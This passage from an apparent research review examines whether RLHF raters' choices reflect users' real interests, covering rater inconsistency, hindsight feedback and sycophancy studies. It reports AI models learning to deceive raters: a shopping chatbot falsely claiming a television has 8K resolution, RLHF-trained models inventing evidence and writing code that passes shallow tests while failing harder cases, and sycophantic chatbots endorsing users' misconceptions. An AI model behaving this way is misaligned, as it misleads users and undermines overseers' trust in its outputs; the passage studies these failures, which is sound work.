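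One experiment tested whether such beliefs influence choices. Before the task, some people watched a simulated car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. People who had seen the crashes favored caution more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015).

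The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no introductory video. Each group had 46 people, and the analysis used only choices that people had made with extreme confidence. The experiment shows that beliefs about a system can influence ratings, but it provides little evidence about how much they do in practice.

Dandekar and colleagues also ran a simulation in which an agent learned from an artificial rater to cross a grid with a cliff. At most levels of randomness in the agent's moves, the agent scored higher when the rater knew about the randomness than when the rater expected perfect control. When half of the moves were random, for example, the agent averaged −7.36 with the informed rater and −8.45 with the rater who expected perfect control. But when only a tenth were random, it averaged 1.47 with the informed rater and 3.11 with the other.

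Suppose one chatbot answer names a relevant court case and another tells the user how to search for one. If the case is real, the rater has good reason to prefer the first answer. But a model trained on many such choices may learn to name cases even when it doesn't know any. Whether raters should try to prevent this is debatable, since their instructions usually concern the answers in front of them. Developers understand the model's weaknesses better and can check for invented cases separately.

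### Where the analogy is weak

Raters have an advantage over most survey respondents because they read the actual answer. The shopper in a choice experiment sees the words "guaranteed tender" and has to imagine the steak. Haghani and colleagues describe food experiments by Yue and Tong in which showing people real products instead of pictures largely reduced hypothetical bias. A rater who reads a joke or a short story has most of the experience that the user will have, but one who reads instructions for fixing a boiler still has to imagine the repair.

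Rating AI answers also involves no price, which helps reduce hypothetical bias. Much of the evidence for this bias concerns people who overstate what they would pay, and the ranking of the tree-planting projects suggests that this error can do little harm when cost isn't part of the choice.

For many requests, raters can also check which answer is better. The closest equivalent in economics is an experiment where researchers tell each participant how much a good is worth to them in cash. Little and colleagues estimate that this makes a significant gap about 44 percentage points less likely, though only about 14 of their 225 comparisons were of this kind. Being able to check should help with rating only if raters do it, because otherwise they can still prefer a wrong calculation written in confident prose.

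### Where the gap should be large

If this account is right, the gap between raters' choices and users' own choices should vary a great deal by request.

| Request | Expected gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A joke or short story | Small | Reading the answer is most of using it |
| Code that the rater can run | Small | The rater can see which version works |
| A fitness plan | Large, in favor of the ambitious plan | Only the user has to do the exercise |
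| Advice to someone who is angry | Large, in favor of the calm answer | The rater isn't angry |
| A sensitive medical question | Moderate, in favor of more warnings | Warnings look responsible and cost the rater little |
| Two good answers of different lengths | Few harmful errors, but an exaggerated preference | The user sees only one of them |

Researchers could test these predictions by asking some people to choose between two answers immediately and others to try both before choosing. Trying the answers should change the winner far more often for fitness plans than for jokes. If it changes the winner about equally often for both, the lack of stakes is probably not the main problem with raters' choices.

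## Do raters hold stable preferences, and do users share them?

A rater may choose differently when shown the same pair again. Suppose Omar, a paid rater, compares the two answers to Ruth's question about her resignation letter. He picks the encouraging one on Monday, then forgets the pair and picks the cautious one on Friday. A rater can also be consistent but disagree with the user, as when Omar picks the cautious answer every time but Ruth would have picked the encouraging one. A user's own ratings can also conflict with what she says she wants. Ruth may say in a survey that she wants frank advice, then give her highest score to an answer that flatters her.

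These problems are easy to confuse, and fixing one may not fix the others. Hiring more raters averages out random changes of mind like Omar's, but it doesn't bring the raters' preferences closer to Ruth's, because a hundred calm people can all agree and still disagree with her.

### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the earlier answers barely predicted the later ones. Converse thought many respondents had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Position* and apply it to the data behind RLHF.

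The psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme problem, which is that people often have no ranking of the options in mind, so they construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question makes salient. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown in 1971 that the result can depend on how the researcher asks. Many people would rather play a bet with a good chance of a modest prize than one with a small chance of a large prize, yet they put a higher price on the second bet.

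A constructed preference still contains some information, because the person weighed real considerations and might weigh them much the same way next time, while a non-attitude contains none. One click looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to ask the same person more than once to tell them apart, and developers rarely do this.

### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues found two public datasets in which people had judged the same or similar things repeatedly. In PRISM, people from dozens of countries chatted with several AI models and scored each answer from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100.

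The team used a language model to turn each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for requests with similar meanings. They used the embeddings to find pairs of similar requests that the same person had judged, and called a pair inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 were (35.7%).

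The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because the team matched requests but not answers. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs contained the same answer twice. In the other 71, a person gave different scores to different answers, as a rater should. The same problem probably affects a check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, where the rate was about 55%. Up to four models replied to each opening request, so many of those pairs may just be a better and a worse reply to the same request.

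The cleanest evidence comes from the 44 cases in which the request, the answer and the model were identical. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of both 89 and 15 to an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache. A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from a single person.

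Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of these 44 cases to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, 4 to confusion or careless reading, and 1 to a real opinion that hadn't settled. On this reading, the greeting gave nobody a reason to prefer anything, while the answer about West could look balanced or evasive depending on what the person had in mind. This is sensible, but the researchers were inferring what people were thinking from the text, and they acknowledge that others might sort the cases differently. They also picked the cases because the scores differed, so the split can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are overall.

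Some of the repeats may have another explanation. In the later turns of a PRISM conversation, people scored two samples from the same model. If the samples were identical, the two scores may have come from a single turn, and would be little evidence of whether opinions last.

Even taken at face value, most of the non-attitudes look fairly harmless. Eighteen of the 25 concerned greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries, where it hardly matters which answer raters choose.

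These are scores, not pairwise choices. A rater might give two answers 80 and 60 on Monday, then 55 and 35 on Friday because she is in a worse mood. Both scores fell by 25 points, but she still prefers the same answer by the same margin. Unstable scores can therefore make choices look less stable than they are. The size of this effect is unclear, because earlier research found comparisons more reliable than scores, while a 2025 study found them about equally reliable.

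### Two ways to ask about a reactor

No rater in PluriHarms saw the same request twice, so it tests whether ratings stay the same when the wording changes. The 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of requests. In four of the pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues think one request is more harmful than the other, so a rater may be right to score them 15 points apart. When they allowed for this, they classed 11.6% of the comparisons as strongly inconsistent, a third of the headline rate.

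The other three pairs, in their view, ask for the same thing in different words.

| Request | Mean harm, first wording | Mean harm, second wording | Raters over 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person scored the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. In the row about the app, more than a fifth of raters changed their scores by over 30 points, but the averages hardly moved because about as much of the movement went up as down. A developer who averaged many raters would lose little there. For the reactor, the averages still differ by 15 points.

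It is debatable whether that difference is a mistake. The first version includes the phrase "ignoring alarms", while the second is about maximizing power output, which sounds a bit more like an engineer and less like a saboteur. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. They also found that the more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points higher for harm. They conclude that inconsistency biases the verdicts towards permissiveness.

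I don't think the evidence gets them that far, and the reason is how they measured consistency here.

The measure of consistency compares how much a rater's scores vary across requests on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across a random set of requests. Suppose one rater scores every request about self-harm above 90, while another gives 90 to a request for encouragement to self-harm and 20 to a question from someone trying to avoid the risks. The second rater counts as less consistent, and her lower score makes her count as more permissive, though she may be drawing finer distinctions. Part of the link between inconsistency and permissiveness may therefore come from how consistency is measured.

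Some verdicts would also change with any change of panel, because some requests are close to the dividing line of 50. In simulations with five raters per request, 17 verdicts changed when all five came from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. The natural benchmark for both counts is the number that change when a random half of the raters is removed.

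### Is it only noise?

One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that statisticians already know how to handle unreliable judges. A reward model can include a reliability for each rater, so that careless raters count for less, or a noise level for each request. If someone picks answer A in 75% of contexts, the model can treat that as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right approach to constructed preferences.

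They object that measuring the amount of noise doesn't identify its cause, and different causes need different treatment. A developer should discard a non-attitude, reword a confusing question, and keep a real difference of opinion. They add that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that mostly go in one direction.

The reply seems right about non-attitudes. If raters choose between two greetings at random, the Bradley–Terry model correctly scores the greetings about equally. The objection is stronger when something pushes many raters the same way, such as a wording that alarms people. No noise model can separate that push from a preference unless the data include other wordings. In both cases, the developer needs repeated judgments.

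Disagreement between raters is weaker evidence of instability than it looks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with several raters per pair, and found that preferences clearly diverged in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. They read samples of these pairs and concluded that most of the disagreements reflected taste or a vague request. Length was a factor in about 40% of the sampled cases, and errors in the answers in 14% to 24%. If one person likes detail and another likes brevity, both can be perfectly stable. (The raters didn't judge the pairs twice, though, so some of what looks like taste could still be chance.)

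Some direct evidence also suggests that raters have stable tastes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed the scores that 1,396 PRISM participants gave to 29,347 answers from 21 models. They estimated how much each person rewarded each of 12 features, such as length, and found lasting differences between people for 5 of them. The differences were largest for length. The average person rewarded longer answers, but if tastes follow a bell curve, the spread implies that roughly one person in eleven would prefer shorter ones.

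Yet when the team estimated each person's tastes from half of their conversations and again from the other half, the two estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. The correlations were nearly as low, at most 0.04, when the team simulated people with stable tastes of the estimated size. Six conversations are too few to measure one person's taste, so the low correlation does not prove that people lack stable tastes. Still, the evidence for lasting differences depends mainly on one statistical model, and a simpler method gave a range for length that included zero.

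### Skipped endings and tired raters

Some instability may come from what raters read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people pairs of chatbot answers with the text blurred, so they had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Each person judged ten of the 1,000 pairs, and three people judged each pair.

The raters were more likely to skip the later parts of answers. A mistake in the last paragraph may therefore have little effect on which answer they choose, though it would matter a great deal to someone following the instructions to the end. Raters also didn't always reject an answer when they did read a faulty passage. In an answer about flavoring beef patties, one rater lingered over the strange claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, but still chose that answer.

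Raters reread something in 54% of trials, most often the answer they ended up choosing. Agreement tended to be higher on pairs where people reread an answer and lower on pairs with long reading times. The difficulty of the pair could affect both rereading and agreement, so making people reread might not improve their choices. Raters also had to reveal the text with a mouse, which is more work than ordinary reading and may have encouraged skipping.

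Stress might matter too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Suppose 20% of judgments come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The overall share choosing it rises by

0.20 × 15 = 3 points,

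from 50% to 53%, say, which gives the comforting answer a lead of 0.12 in reward. Hiring more raters under the same conditions leaves the 3 points where they are.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 20% and the 15 points are invented. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, who see violent and abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no direct evidence from people who compare answers. They propose an audit that would check, for example, whether raters favor validating answers more as they see more distressing material. Only the companies and their contractors have the records needed to run that test. If the hypothesis is right, a strained rater might favor Ruth's encouraging answer.

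### Having a conversation and reading one

The most direct way to compare raters with users is to have people talk to a chatbot and rate it, then have outsiders rate the same conversations. Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) did this in *Online vs Offline*, using 1,920 conversations between paid participants and four older chatbots designed for empathy or small talk. The participants acted out emotional situations, and three outsiders rated each conversation.

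The outsiders' ratings correlated with the participants' at only 0.32. If the scores follow a bell curve, the two groups would put two randomly chosen conversations in the same order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

The outsiders also barely agreed with one another, and the average of three ratings that differ so much can't correlate closely with anything. The text does seem to have contained the necessary information, because GPT-4, given the same conversations and detailed instructions, reached a correlation of 0.58. So the outsiders' absence from the conversation doesn't fully explain their poor results.

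The outsiders did much better when scores were averaged over many conversations. Their average scores for the chatbots correlated with the participants' at 0.97, but there were only four chatbots, and the outsiders could clearly separate just one from the rest. When Svikhnushina and Pu compared the rank order alone, the correlation was 0.61 and not statistically significant. Still, averaging partly cancels errors about individual conversations. Outsiders may therefore be good enough to rank models on a leaderboard but still bad at judging which answer a particular user would like, which matters for reward models because they have to score particular answers.

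In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), Numaya, Moriya and colleagues ran a smaller test with newer models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. People described an emotional experience of their own in half of the conversations and asked about an assigned topic, such as the piano, in the other half. Three outsiders, told to judge as if they were the user, rated 96 of the 314 conversations.

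The correlation between how much the outsiders liked a conversation and how much the user had liked it was 0.14 for emotional conversations and 0.35 for informative ones. At those levels, the outsiders would put two random conversations in the same order as the users roughly 55% and 62% of the time, respectively. The lower figure for emotional conversations fits the prediction that raters have more trouble with a user's feelings than with facts. But each figure comes from about 50 conversations, so the difference could easily be chance.

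Users liked a chatbot more when they felt it talked like them, but outsiders could not tell when users felt this way. One woman told the chatbot about a surprise party for her fiftieth birthday, and it replied with "Wow" and "That's awesome!" She rated it 5 out of 5 for matching her style, while outsiders rated it 2.67 on average.

Both studies take the user's satisfaction at the time as the standard, so the user is right by definition. The conversations users enjoyed more did not necessarily do them more good. Neither study used pairwise choices. Comparing two replies to one message is easier for an outsider than scoring whole conversations on different subjects, so raters may do better in pairwise comparisons than these correlations suggest.

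### What people say they want

Unlike most raters, PRISM's participants wrote their own requests. Before their conversations, they also rated how important various qualities of an AI's answers were to them. Helpfulness and factual accuracy averaged about 89 out of 100, and reflecting the person's own values averaged 54. Chen and colleagues could therefore check whether people favored answers with the qualities they had said were important.

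Length had the strongest association with scores of any feature the team measured, although the survey hadn't asked about it. Among answers to the same request, one that was a standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings were associated with scores about 2 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with scores about 2 points lower.

In an initial analysis, people who said they cared more about a quality did not, on average, show a stronger preference for answers that scored higher on a simple text measure of it. For factual content, the measure was the density of numbers and capitalized words.

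But most of the text measures were poor. Participants hardly found answers full of numbers and names more factual. So the team looked instead at which models *other* participants had found factual, creative or safe. People who put a high priority on a quality tended to give higher scores to the models that others thought strong in it. The effect was small but clear, about 0.9 points for a one-standard-deviation increase in both the priority and the model's perceived strength, and it disappeared when the team matched priorities with the wrong qualities. Much of the apparent gap between what people said they valued and what they rewarded had come from measuring the qualities badly.

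Specific complaints were more informative about participants' preferences on length. Some participants asked for shorter or longer answers in their written comments. Those who asked for shorter ones favored long answers less in their other conversations, including later ones. A developer may learn less from Ruth's general wish for "frank advice" than from her remark that the last answer went on too long.

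Knowing people's stated priorities and written comments didn't help much with predicting their choices. A model that knew nothing about the individual correctly predicted which of two answers a person would score higher in 65.8% of cases. Adding stated priorities brought no detectable improvement, and adding written comments raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Improving the general model raised it by 1.11 points. Chen and colleagues also cite a study of 60 readers choosing between pairs of creative texts, in which the readers' stated tastes were of limited use for modeling their choices.

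Participants may not know what they want, or they may score long answers too highly. But they also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and sometimes they must have been right. Their stated priorities are closer to the standard of informed reflection, although they gave them before seeing any of the answers, and their scores are closer to satisfaction at the time. When the two conflict, the data don't show which to trust.

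### Votes from an audience

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, used data from outside the rating task, studying 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked the answers to each question by votes, then asked AI models to write answers aimed at different levels of popularity.

When trying to write more popular answers, the models added more evidence, explanation and step-by-step argument. The real answers that did well tended instead to have more emotional appeal and more memorable phrasing, and answers with explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer votes. The team calls this a gap between "AI preference" and user engagement, but "AI preference" here means what AI models produce when they try to be popular, not what human raters choose.

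AI models were also bad at judging which real answers had done well. Across four models, the average correlation between the model's ranking and the real one ranged from −0.13 to 0.18. This is a reason to doubt that an AI grader can predict popularity, but not necessarily that it can recognize a good answer.

The study used human raters only at the end, when the team showed 100 people an AI answer beside a human-written one and asked which they would rather like or endorse. The raters preferred the AI answer in 60% of 134 pairs, and in 67% of 132 pairs after the team revised the AI answers to explain less. They usually recognized which answer was human but often still preferred the AI answer.

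This doesn't show that raters' choices conflict with users' behavior, because nobody posted the AI answers, and they might have attracted plenty of votes. Votes are also an odd measure of what the user values. A vote is a real choice, but it takes almost no effort, and it depends on who saw the answer and when. Most voters were not the person who asked the question, and they may reward a witty answer that is useless to that person.

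A more direct test would show raters two real answers to the same question, with the votes hidden, and check how often they pick the one with more votes. Asking the person who posted the question which answer they used would be even better.

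## Do the answers people prefer leave them better off?

A user who rates answers to her own request knows what she wanted, but she usually rates them before acting on them. Her rating is therefore partly a prediction of how useful each answer will be. If she predicts wrongly, the answer she prefers can leave her worse off than the one she rejects. How often this happens seems to depend heavily on the task.

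### Rating a television before it arrives

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online shop that sells three televisions. A customer needs 8K resolution and wants to pay as little as possible. The shop's chatbot has the product details, but the customer can't see them.

| Television | Price | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified |
| C | $1,438 | 8K |

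An honest chatbot recommends C. A dishonest one claims that B also has 8K resolution, so the customer buys B. If she rates the conversation immediately, the dishonest chatbot gets the higher score, because she thinks she has saved $428. Training on that rating makes the chatbot more likely to repeat the false claim. If she waits until the television arrives and finds that it isn't 8K, the honest chatbot gets the higher score. Liang and colleagues call the later rating hindsight and the immediate one foresight, because the customer has to predict how her purchase will turn out.

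The chatbot influences the forecast that determines its score. This is a bigger problem than poor forecasting alone, where many of the customers' mistakes would cancel out. The chatbot can raise its score by helping a customer choose a better television or by making her too optimistic about a bad one, and the second is often easier. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever scored well. A paid rater who reads the conversation won't correct the score if he also believes the chatbot's false claim.

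### How much hindsight is enough?

Liang and colleagues prove a result about how much of the future an evaluator needs to see. In their model, the user talks to the assistant and then acts, and each period afterwards brings her some reward. Her utility is the total, with later rewards discounted:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a reward loses 10% of its value with each period of delay.

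Suppose she sees what would happen for N periods after each of two conversations, and then says which conversation she prefers. Later events could still change which one is really better, but discounting limits their effect. If the best and worst possible rewards in one period differ by D, the part she hasn't seen can change the difference in utility by at most

D × γ^(N+1) ÷ (1 − γ).

Her choices follow the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry formula, so limiting the error in utility also limits the error in her choices. For example, when D is 1, γ is 0.9 and one conversation is really better by 1, she would choose it 73% of the time if she could see everything.

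| Periods she sees | Largest possible error in utility | How often she picks the better conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | Anywhere from 0% to 100% |
| 20 | 1.09 | 48% to 89% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 72% to 74% |

With enough hindsight, her choices get as close as we like to those of someone who can see the whole future. The proof assumes that she sees the real consequences of both conversations and knows how good they are. This is a strong assumption for a decision like Ruth's, where nobody can observe what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

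### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Developers can't sell thousands of people bad televisions to find out whether they regret buying them, so Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate the customer's decision and its outcome. The simulator bases the outcome only on the product details, so the chatbot can't improve it by exaggerating. The simulator's mistakes could still affect training. If it overrated one brand, for example, training would favor recommending that brand.

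They scored each purchase by a measure they call true utility. A customer who buys nothing gets 0, and one whose television lacks the required feature gets −1. Otherwise her score is the price of the cheapest suitable television divided by the price she paid, so buying C scores 1 and buying A scores 0.77.

The team trained some of Meta's small Llama models on immediate feedback and others on feedback given after the simulated customer learned whether her purchase met her requirement. They then tested two of the trained chatbots with 200 people, each of whom had a shopping task with an assigned requirement.

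| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated customers** | | |
| Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| True utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| **Human participants** | | |
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

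The human participants were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots at first, so immediate ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer either one. But customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback ended up worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing.

The outcomes were hypothetical too, since nobody spent their own money or took a television home. The feedback used in training came from simulated customers. Liang and colleagues checked these against people, and in all ten scenarios the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people. Ten scenarios aren't many, but the result makes it less likely that the simulated customers were unusually gullible.

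Training with hindsight didn't make the chatbot entirely honest. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot told her that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. If she buys the expensive one, she will find that its racks adjust as promised, but she may never learn that she overpaid by $180, because hindsight about a purchase doesn't reveal what the alternatives were like.

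### Wrong answers that look right

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found evidence that recorded human preferences can favor answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful. But when Sharma's team tested whether such answers fool people, they used a model they had told to deceive, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. It remained unclear whether ordinary training would produce misleading answers without such an instruction.

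Wen and colleagues tested this with questions about passages several thousand words long. A model chose one of two possible answers and argued for it. A rater then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and earned $3 for a correct decision or $1.50 for a wrong one. The team then trained the model with RLHF, using a reward model based on votes from Arena.

Raters approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often after the model was trained, although the answers were hardly any more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. The trained model was better at defending its mistakes, for instance by picking out favorable passages or inventing evidence. The raters had money at stake, so indifference can't explain the results, and higher stakes alone might not have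 prevented them.

The team also ran a programming experiment. Raters could run the code, so the earlier argument about hypothetical bias would predict a small gap. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. After the model's training, they approved its programs 14.3 points more often, although correctness again barely improved, and they accepted wrong programs 18.3 points more often. Students typically tried two or three simple tests. The trained model wrote programs that passed tests like these but failed on more difficult cases, and its code was harder to read.

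That experiment rewarded the model for passing the two simplest available tests instead of training it on human judgments. The team chose those tests to imitate the students' checks, so the experiment shows what happens when training rewards passing a shallow check. A rater who checks more thoroughly should be harder to fool. The raters were also in a hurry, though many users are too, and the models were small by current standards.

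### Help that doesn't help

A correct answer can still be of little use to the person who receives it. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured usefulness more directly by giving 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. It randomly assigned each programmer to one of several AI models or to no AI. Some models suggested code as programmers typed, and others answered questions in a chat window.

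Programmers worked faster with models that scored higher on standard coding tests, although a big lead on the tests didn't always mean a big gain in speed. The team also recorded two signs of preference, how often programmers accepted a suggestion and how often they copied code from the chat. These were correlated with how helpful the programmers thought the AI was, but not with how well they did.

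These programmers were making real choices for themselves when they accepted suggestions, so guessing what somebody else wanted can't be the problem. One possible explanation is that accepting code takes a single keystroke, while discovering that it doesn't work can take several minutes.

The strongest model in that study was GPT-4o, which is now old. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) later found a similar problem with a slightly newer model and a different kind of help. They asked 24 students to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. A separate model identified misconceptions in the students' questions and passed them to both chatbots. The sycophantic one endorsed them and the other corrected them.

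The team scored the repairs from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (all errors fixed). Students averaged 49.3% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one. Yet they rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. One student spent several rounds trying to make irrelevant code run, and later explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

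The experiment suggests that the students couldn't tell which chatbot was worse, not that they preferred the worse one, though with only 24 students it could have missed a modest difference in ratings. If raters can't tell either, about half will choose each answer, and a reward model will learn little about which advice is correct. Other features, such as length or tone, could then determine which answer scores higher.

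### Taking the user's side

Ruth's request differs from a programming task because she may partly want sympathy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied requests much like hers in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than human advisers did.

They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots for eight rounds. According to a 2025 version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the team told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as the opposite.

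On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply. The effects on both judgments were larger in these experiments.

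The people who were less willing to apologize may not have been worse off. In the imagined conflicts, voters on the website Reddit had decided that the user was in the wrong, so the user probably owed an apology. In the real conflicts, nobody had heard the other side, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The study also measured what people intended to do about their conflicts, not what they did.

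A bigger limitation is that Cheng and colleagues, as they acknowledge, had no neutral chatbot for comparison. They compared a chatbot that approved of everybody with one that condemned everybody. Some of the difference may have come from people apologizing because the condemning chatbot told them they had behaved unacceptably, and the ratings may partly reflect how unpleasant it was to be told that.

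*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. The earlier study used different measures, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the newer result suggests that one flattering conversation may do less harm than the earlier comparison with a disapproving chatbot implies.

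### Why 54.6% chose the flatterer

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to asking users to compare AI answers. They had 500 people describe a personal situation they wanted advice on, then discuss it briefly with three unlabeled chatbots. The sycophantic chatbot supported the user's views, another challenged them and the third stayed neutral. People then chose the chatbot they would most want to continue talking to, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with about 33% expected if people had chosen at random.

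People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say it had understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to call theirs the easiest to talk to. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they said their favorite gave the most useful advice. So usefulness doesn't explain why the sycophantic chatbot won. But the result doesn't show that people knowingly gave up better advice, since many may have thought the chatbot that understood them best also gave the most useful advice.

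To see what happens with repeated use, the team recruited 1,400 people for a three-week study. Most had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a control group had none. The topics were situations where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations, found them more helpful, and were more inclined to act on the advice than people who used either of the other chatbots. By the end, they were nearly as willing to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

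Many other outcomes hardly differed from the neutral group's. These participants spent about as much time with other people, felt about as well understood by them, and were about as willing to admit they might be wrong. Their general emotional well-being was no different either. The drop in social satisfaction was small, and the team had planned to treat that measure as exploratory. Three weeks may be too short for serious harm to appear. Some benefit could have appeared in that time, but the better mood after each conversation did not carry over into the rest of people's lives.

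None of these measures shows whether the advice was good. The team did find that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others. Someone who followed it might still be satisfied three weeks later, even if it had hurt a friend or partner.

### More accurate and less popular

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether people like an assistant more when it flatters them more. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini and told one, the "objective" version, to judge claims on their merits and disagree politely where necessary. They told two sycophantic versions to be agreeable, one mildly and the other even at the expense of the facts. The fourth had no special instructions.

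All four versions did about equally well on ordinary test questions. But when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective version still answered 81.9% of questions correctly, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one.

In the first of two experiments with people, 200 participants discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated the objective version lower than each of the others for respect and satisfaction. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 out of 5, and the ordinary version's was 4.41.

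The sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one on any of these ratings, perhaps because the ordinary version was already agreeable. In tests of whether models echo a user's stated opinions, it agreed between 72% and 80% of the time. If so, making a typical assistant even more flattering may do little to raise its ratings, while making it more independent could lower them.

The results do not show that participants preferred inaccurate answers. The accuracy scores came from separate test questions, and researchers cannot mark an answer as correct when the question is whether everyone should work four days a week. The versions also differed in warmth, so people may have objected to how the objective version disagreed with them rather than to the disagreement itself. Naveed and Fain acknowledge both problems.

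The other experiment measured a practical outcome, the quality of people's emails. A different group of 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbors. They revised each email with feedback from one of the four versions. An AI grader that wasn't told which version had given the feedback scored the drafts from 0 to 5.

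| Version | Correct after pressure | Words added to email | Improvement in email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 14.7 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 8.9 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 6.7 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 8.8 | 0.24 |

The final emails did not differ significantly in quality, and the estimates were fairly precise. Each of the other versions of the assistant probably changed the final score by no more than about 0.2 points in either direction compared with the ordinary version. Whether the assistant was objective or flattering seemed to make little difference for a short email. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since most people can explain without help that they received the wrong headphones.

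### When ratings follow outcomes

Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment is also evidence in favor of ratings. Among people who used the chatbot trained with hindsight, immediate satisfaction was significantly correlated with true utility, so happier customers tended to have made better purchases. The correlation was not significant among people who used the other chatbot. The tasks and the rating scale were the same, so the most likely explanation is that customers can judge advice reasonably well when the chatbot tells them the truth.

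The programming students in Wen and colleagues' experiment also had some ability to judge programs. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the program was correct, compared with 0.63 between different students' verdicts. Someone who looked only at these figures might reasonably have used the students' approval as a reward.

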